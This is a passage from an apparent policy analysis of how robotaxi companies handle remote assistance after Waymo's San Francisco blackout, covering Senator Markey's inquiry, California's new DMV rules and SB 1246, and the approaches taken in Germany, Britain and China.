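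Employing that many people all year for a few bad evenings would be expensive. It would be cheaper to certify other staff for one type of request, such as confirming a dark junction, and call on them when an alert goes off. Waymo has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, but it describes them as coordinating its response, not as answering requests from cars.

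Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and formerly advised NHTSA, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and ensure that companies have a backup for a "catastrophic failure". Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* also reports that she and Koopman both favour extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size. Such a threshold fits the evidence fairly well, since a stall that would be a nuisance in a fleet of 20 cars can close a district when the fleet has 800. But a rule that only required more agents would have helped little in Wuhan.

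Waymo told the utilities commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. That is hard to accept after an ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes, even if the company has since fixed the cause.

#### Fewer cars on the road

A company can also reduce the number of cars that might ask for help. In the model with a 60-second handling time, 70 agents can keep up with about 420 cars. The other 409 cars in the fleet lengthen the queue without increasing the number of cars driving, which stays at about 350. Waymo could therefore have withdrawn half the fleet before the queue formed and kept as many cars driving.

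Withdrawing cars during the emergency is harder. Each car has to cross dark junctions on its way to a depot, and may send more requests. The depots may also have lost power, as some of Waymo's facilities had that afternoon. Waymo dealt with part of the problem by telling its cars to pull over and park, then bringing them back in waves. Some people may also depend on robotaxis to get home or to leave a dangerous area, and their number will grow with the fleet.

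A company can set limits before a planned event. Mandelman wants state regulators to consider keeping Waymos off the streets during major events. Capping the number of cars near the Presidio and requiring a minimum battery charge would probably have prevented most of the trouble on 4 July with less disruption to riders than a ban. Waymo points out that it has served other large events successfully, including football World Cup matches.

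#### Where the cars wait

A company can also change where its cars wait, since a single Waymo in the middle of a junction can block an ambulance. Smith has argued for four years that SAE should set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs at Level 3, which requires a person ready to take over, rather than Level 4.

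That label would be awkward for a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo could answer that nearly all its cars drove on without anyone taking over, and that the law expects any driver to stop before a dark junction. Neither point justifies staying there for several minutes. A car that gets no answer within, say, 30 seconds could turn off or pull over before the junction, if it has room, and wait there.

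This remedy would help when remote agents are slow to respond or the connection fails, provided the ADS can carry it out alone. A draft Chinese standard, completed after the Wuhan stall, would require something similar when remote assistance fails. The remedy would not have helped much in the Presidio, where other traffic had boxed the cars in.

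## What regulators have asked for and required

The United States has no general federal standard for remote assistance. Most of the pressure on companies has come from an inquiry by Senator Markey, who could only ask questions, and from California, which can refuse a permit.

### The Senate inquiry

On 3 February 2026 Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and asked for answers by 17 February. At a hearing on 4 February, Peña confirmed that Waymo had agents in the Philippines. Aurora and Waymo met the deadline. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox replied on 3 March, and Tesla on 26 March. Markey's staff sent follow-up questions and were still receiving answers two days before they published their report on 31 March.

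Markey asked seven companies how many remote sessions their vehicles started per mile or per trip, and in what share of those sessions a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. None of them gave either number.

| Company | What it disclosed about frequency | Its reason for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | That it "varies" | Operational details are proprietary; offered a private briefing |
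| May Mobility | That it changes constantly | Confidential, and not comparable between companies |
| Motional | The share of interactions that involve static obstacles | Gave none |
| Nuro | That its ADS handles most situations alone | Security, privacy and confidentiality |
| Tesla | That agents help only when the car or a rider asks | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | That requests per mile have fallen and the ADS resolves most of them | Trade secrets; the raw number is "not material" |
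| Zoox | Nothing | Gave none |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says all seven companies refused to provide the numbers. That slightly overstates what Motional and Zoox did, since they left the numbers out of their letters without comment, but the office had asked every company for more information afterwards.

Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional said there had been none. Waymo treated the information as confidential. Its letter was dated five weeks after its agent's wrong answer about the Austin school bus, which Waymo may not have counted as a near miss because the car hit nobody. The NTSB described the agent's part in that incident two weeks after the letter, so the best-documented mistake by a remote agent came to light through a federal investigation rather than Markey's questions.

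### The case for disclosing request rates

Markey's office argues that the public should know how much companies' vehicles still depend on people, because the companies promise to remove human error from driving. This is a fair point about advertising but a weaker one about safety, since a car can request remote help without nearly crashing.

The office's better argument, which it makes only in passing, is that the cars wait for answers on public streets. A city that expects 800 robotaxis needs to know how many will stop when the traffic lights fail, and how quickly the company can get them moving. Nobody outside the company can estimate this without knowing how often the cars need an answer and how long an agent takes to give one.

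#### Trade secrets

McNamara wrote that the figures would give competitors "deep insights" into Waymo's engineering progress and its plans for growth. The claim has some merit. A competitor that learned how often Waymo's cars need an answer could estimate what Waymo spends on agents and how fast that cost is falling, although it would not learn how to build a car that needs less help.

Waymo has also disclosed some of this already. McNamara's letter lists "operator-to-vehicle ratios" among the confidential items, but it also gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet. California's quarterly data, which competitors can follow, show that Waymo's cars made long stops involving remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the summer of 2026.

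The objection is more convincing for detailed figures. Rates for each city and each type of request would show where Waymo's software is weak, and perhaps where the company plans to expand. A regulator could collect these rates in confidence and publish only totals for the whole fleet, after a delay of several months.

#### Security

Owens, of Nuro, wrote that a detailed public answer could create security vulnerabilities. Waymo made a similar argument about its incident records and internal procedures, but cited only competition for its request rate.

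That seems the right place to draw the line. An attacker could use a list of what makes a car stop and ask for help, or the number of simultaneous requests that would overwhelm an operations centre, but an average number of requests per 1,000 miles provides neither.

#### Measures that do not compare

May Mobility's objection is the hardest to answer. Nicole DuPuis, who leads its policy work, wrote that the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading" because companies have no standard way of counting.

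In a hypothetical example, company A's cars send 100 requests per 1,000 miles. The ADS resolves 95 of them, and the other five each hold the car for ten seconds. Company B's cars send ten requests over the same distance, and each holds the car for a minute. Company A's cars therefore spend 50 seconds waiting and company B's spend ten minutes, even though company A appears to need ten times as much help if only requests are counted.

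In 2023, readers mistook Cruise's count of every remote assistance session its cars started for the number of times a person had rescued them. A raw rate of sessions could also do harm if companies competed to lower it, because the easiest way is to make cars request help less often, including when they should request it.

But this is a reason to adopt a common definition, not a reason for secrecy. California's utilities commission wrote one for long stops. The 120-second threshold is crude, and Waymo has reasonable complaints about what the definition includes, but every company has to count the same thing. A similar definition for remote assistance could cover only requests that keep a vehicle from moving, and companies could record how long each lasted.

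### What followed in Washington

On the day of the report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also released a letter to Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, urging the agency to investigate how companies use remote staff. NHTSA does not appear to have published a reply. Markey promised a bill that would set standards for latency and for agents' location and qualifications, along with reporting requirements. Another of his bills, the AV Safety Data Act, would require companies to report more about the limits of automated driving.

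The March report concluded that no federal standards govern remote assistance, but there is at least one partial exception. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, so the company needed an exemption from NHTSA to operate it. According to Nalevanko, the exemption expressly permits Zoox to use remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. NHTSA can therefore regulate remote assistance when a company needs its permission. However, the exemption's terms bind only Zoox, and Waymo's cars have ordinary controls, so they don't need the same exemption.

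Congress has mostly taken up other aspects of the subject. The House bill on driverless trucks deals with where remote staff work, and a federal bill on emergency response followed in July 2026. By then, several states were already acting on emergencies. Texas, for example, introduced licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

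### California's motor vehicle rules

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless vehicle may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. The DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026 and is phasing them in.

#### Remote staff

California's new regulations set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some requirements already existed. In March, before the DMV adopted the regulations, Zoox told Markey that it trained its agents to meet a state rule, and Nuro wrote that the DMV reviewed its California agents and added them to its permits.

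The California DMV's first draft used its own definitions of the two jobs. Companies objected that these didn't match industry practice, and the department replaced them with definitions aligned with SAE J3016, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). The change spares companies from working with two sets of terms, but it also brings the standard's weaknesses into state law, including its unclear treatment of object classification.

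#### Emergency crews

The rules for emergencies are much more specific. They implement a 2024 state law and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026), take effect on 1 July 2026. A company must keep a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. An official beside a car must be able to reach a person just as quickly through the car's voice link. Whoever answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

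The 53-minute hold on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout would have exceeded the new limit more than a hundredfold.

Officials can also send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which marks an area its vehicles must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, but that deadline doesn't cover how long the cars take to leave. A car can't leave if it is boxed in by traffic, as many Waymos were in the Presidio three days after the rule took effect.

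Since 1 July, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car commit a traffic violation. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A notice could bring a case like the Austin school bus to the DMV's attention even without a crash, if an officer saw it.

#### Reporting and restrictions

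The DMV no longer asks companies to count disengagements because it decided the counts "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies testing with a driver on board must instead report failures that prevent the ADS from driving reliably and force the driver to take over. The new figures should be more useful, since disengagement reports included precautionary takeovers, but the change also ends a long public record.

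Companies must now report "immobilizations" of driverless cars. The DMV's explanation links these to manual intervention, such as a person getting in to drive the car or, if it has no controls, a remote driver supporting it. If a stop counts only when it requires that kind of intervention, at most about 60 of the 1,593 long stops on the day of the blackout would count, because in the rest the car eventually drove on by itself.

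The regulations also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather without suspending its whole permit. The November 2026 freeway ban was one such restriction. The DMV said that Waymo's cars posed an "imminent hazard" on freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). A limit on fleet size would suit a shortage of agents better, because the DMV could stop a company from adding cars until the company showed that it could answer all its existing cars in an emergency.

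### The utilities commission's questions

In August 2025, the commission opened R.25-08-013, a proceeding on robotaxi passenger service that covers permits, airports and children travelling alone, among other topics. On 6 January 2026, the judge handling the case added questions about the blackout, including how many vehicles had stopped, for how long, why, and how the stops affected emergency services.

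The questions did not cover how many requests Waymo's agents had received, how many agents were on duty or how long each answer took. Waymo replied that response times had been "longer than typical" and gave no figures.

Waymo does support some disclosure rules that would affect its competitors. In the same filing, it asked the commission to require companies whose drivers must supervise the software to tell passengers so, and to bar those companies from calling their service a "robotaxi".

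The proceeding is still open. The commission is well placed to define a waiting time for remote assistance because it already collects data on long stops. Companies would only need to add when the car sent a request, when an agent opened it and when the answer arrived. All seven companies told Markey that they log their remote sessions, so they should already have most of this data.

### The ratio that California dropped

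Senator Dave Cortese's bill SB 1246 originally required at least one remote agent for every three robotaxis. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from Cortese's office, says the aim was to end "the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles with no accountability". In May 2026 legislators loosened the ratio to one for every five, according to a legislative analysis of the amendments. That ratio was still in the bill when the Assembly Transportation Committee considered it on 22 June, but the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September does not include the ratio.

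Cortese's description doesn't fit Waymo well, since Waymo's agents answer requests and don't monitor cars. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how a fleet performs, such as how many requests it sends per hour, trip or mile. That is correct, but the companies won't publish these figures, so legislators would have had no data to base a rule on.

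Requiring one agent for every five vehicles would have been expensive. Waymo has roughly 2,100 vehicles in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so it would have needed about 420 agents for those two cities, six times as many as it had on duty worldwide in February. Its long stops in California probably keep only about six agents busy at a time. Even with a generous allowance for short requests and busy evenings, most of the 420 would have had little to do.

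One agent for every five cars would probably have been enough in the blackout, though. With 829 cars in the area, that ratio would have meant 166 agents, and in the model of that evening about 138 agents could keep up with the requests even if each one took a minute.

#### What the law requires instead

Most of SB 1246 takes effect on 1 July 2028. From then on, a company must have enough staff for its remote agents to "immediately respond" whenever a vehicle or an official needs them, except during wider telecommunications failures outside the company's control. It must also secure enough network capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it expects at once.

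The rule comes closer to the real problem than a ratio does, because it concerns whether remote staff answer. But the law doesn't define "immediately", and each company estimates its peak number of sessions from its own hazard analysis. A company that hadn't considered a blackout would have planned for too few sessions. How well the rule works will therefore depend on how closely the DMV examines those plans.

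The exception is also broad. Waymo could have argued that it covered some of the delays in the blackout, because mobile networks failed too.

The law is stricter about in-person help. Companies must immediately send a technician when a car is stuck and blocking traffic, or when an emergency official asks for one. An earlier version would have required the technician to arrive within 10 minutes, and a later one within 20 minutes in 90% of cases. The final version leaves arrival times to guidelines that the DMV must adopt by July 2028. If a failure stops many cars at once, the company must tell the city where they are.

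For vehicles without a steering wheel and pedals, remote staff must be able to do at least one of three things: switch the vehicle off, put it in neutral so that an official can move it, or make it move as the official directs. The law therefore does not require Zoox to adopt remote driving.

Cities can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or give the required notice, and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. If all three Waymos known to have hindered emergency services in the blackout had met those conditions, the second penalty would have totaled at most $30,000. These penalties do not apply when remote agents are slow to answer. The DMV can enforce the duty to answer promptly through permits, because a company must certify that it complies before the DMV renews its permit or lets it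 expand.

Companies must also give the DMV quarterly records on stuck vehicles, crashes, technicians' response times and requests from officials, and the department will publish a summary for each company. The required records do not include how often vehicles ask for help, so that figure, which all seven companies withheld from Markey, could remain secret after the law takes effect.

### Germany, Britain and China

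Germany has gone furthest in writing into law how driverless vehicles and remote staff interact. It amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, and added detailed requirements by ordinance in 2022. Every such vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve manoeuvres and switch off its automated driving. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly.

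Under section 1e of the Act, the vehicle must stop in a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. It must then propose possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor the data needed to decide whether to approve one. For other problems, it is enough that the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre and the vehicle can carry it out by itself. The vehicle must check the specified manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger people.

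This resembles May Mobility's method, but the law requires it. It also gives the person a clearer question. The agent in Austin was asked only a question of fact, whereas a German supervisor would be asked to approve a proposal to pass the bus, and so would know what the vehicle would do with the answer. That helps only if the software detects that passing might be illegal, and even then a hurried supervisor could wrongly approve the proposal.

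The ordinance requires supervisors to have high qualifications, such as an engineering degree or a technician's certificate, but does not specify how many vehicles each may supervise. The qualifications seem better suited to diagnosing a faulty vehicle than to judging a traffic situation, and they would make a large staff expensive.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates the company more than the individual agent. When nobody inside the vehicle is in charge of the journey, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The Act sets no staffing ratio and leaves the detailed duties to regulations. It makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they have required. A British regulator that used those powers to ask Markey's questions could expect answers, but it might not publish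 them.

In 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines that let driverless taxis rely on remote staff in designated areas if the city government agreed. The guidelines set a ratio of one remote operator for every three vehicles, which has since been relaxed. At the original ratio, a fleet of 1,000 cars, about the size of Baidu's in Wuhan, would need more than 330 remote staff.

### A ratio, a time limit or published figures

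Some regulators would rather not fix the ratio of remote operators to vehicles in law. In November 2026 the District of Columbia considered a proposal to let an agency set that ratio, along with the operators' hours and licence requirements, but the proposal failed to advance. An agency could have changed the ratio faster than a legislature as the software improved, but it would still have needed data from the companies to choose a sensible one.

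The failures so far had different causes, and each of the main proposals would have helped with only some of them.

| Failure | Fixed ratio | Limit on waiting time | Published request rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about a school bus in Austin | Little effect | Might make it worse by hurrying agents | Little effect without error rates |
| Long waits in the San Francisco blackout | Would probably have prevented most of them, at high cost | Addresses them directly | Might have given warning |
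| Baidu's mass stall in Wuhan | Little effect | Helps only if cars must act when nobody answers | Little effect |
| Tesla's crashes under remote control | No effect | No effect | Would show how common such driving is |

A limit on how long a stopped car can wait for remote help looks like the best rule for the problem that has disrupted a city most. It measures the delay that matters to the people behind the car, and it lets the company choose a remedy, whereas a required ratio of agents to cars rewards only hiring. Waymo could meet the limit by hiring agents, withdrawing cars or reducing the number of questions that keep a car from moving.

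To work, the limit would have to apply to each city and each hour, including the worst ones, because one bad evening would barely change a three-month average. Waymo's cars made 161,824 long stops with remote help in California between July and September 2026, so a blackout with 1,593 such stops would have added only about 1% to the total. A company could meet a target for 95% of requests over the quarter and still block traffic in a district for an evening.

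The clock should also stop when an agent opens the request, not when the agent answers. Otherwise companies would have a reason to hurry an agent who is checking whether a bus has its stop arms out. The DMV could apply this to California's requirement that agents be able to "immediately respond" by setting a limit in seconds.

The rule also needs to require the car to get out of the way by itself when nobody can respond because the network is down or the centre is full. Otherwise, the rule would lapse in the same emergencies in which California's exception applies.

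Publishing quarterly figures is a weaker remedy by itself, because it doesn't get stopped cars moving. But a regulator needs the same data to set a reasonable time limit and to tell whether a company is meeting it. The most useful figures would be the number of requests that keep a car from moving, the longest waits, and the error rate in a sample of answers that a second agent had checked, which is the only one of the three relevant to the school bus case.

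A ratio might still be useful as a default. A regulator could require one agent for every five vehicles from any company that keeps its figures secret, and waive this for any company that publishes them and meets the time limit. Waymo would then have to decide whether keeping its request rate secret was worth paying several hundred extra agents.
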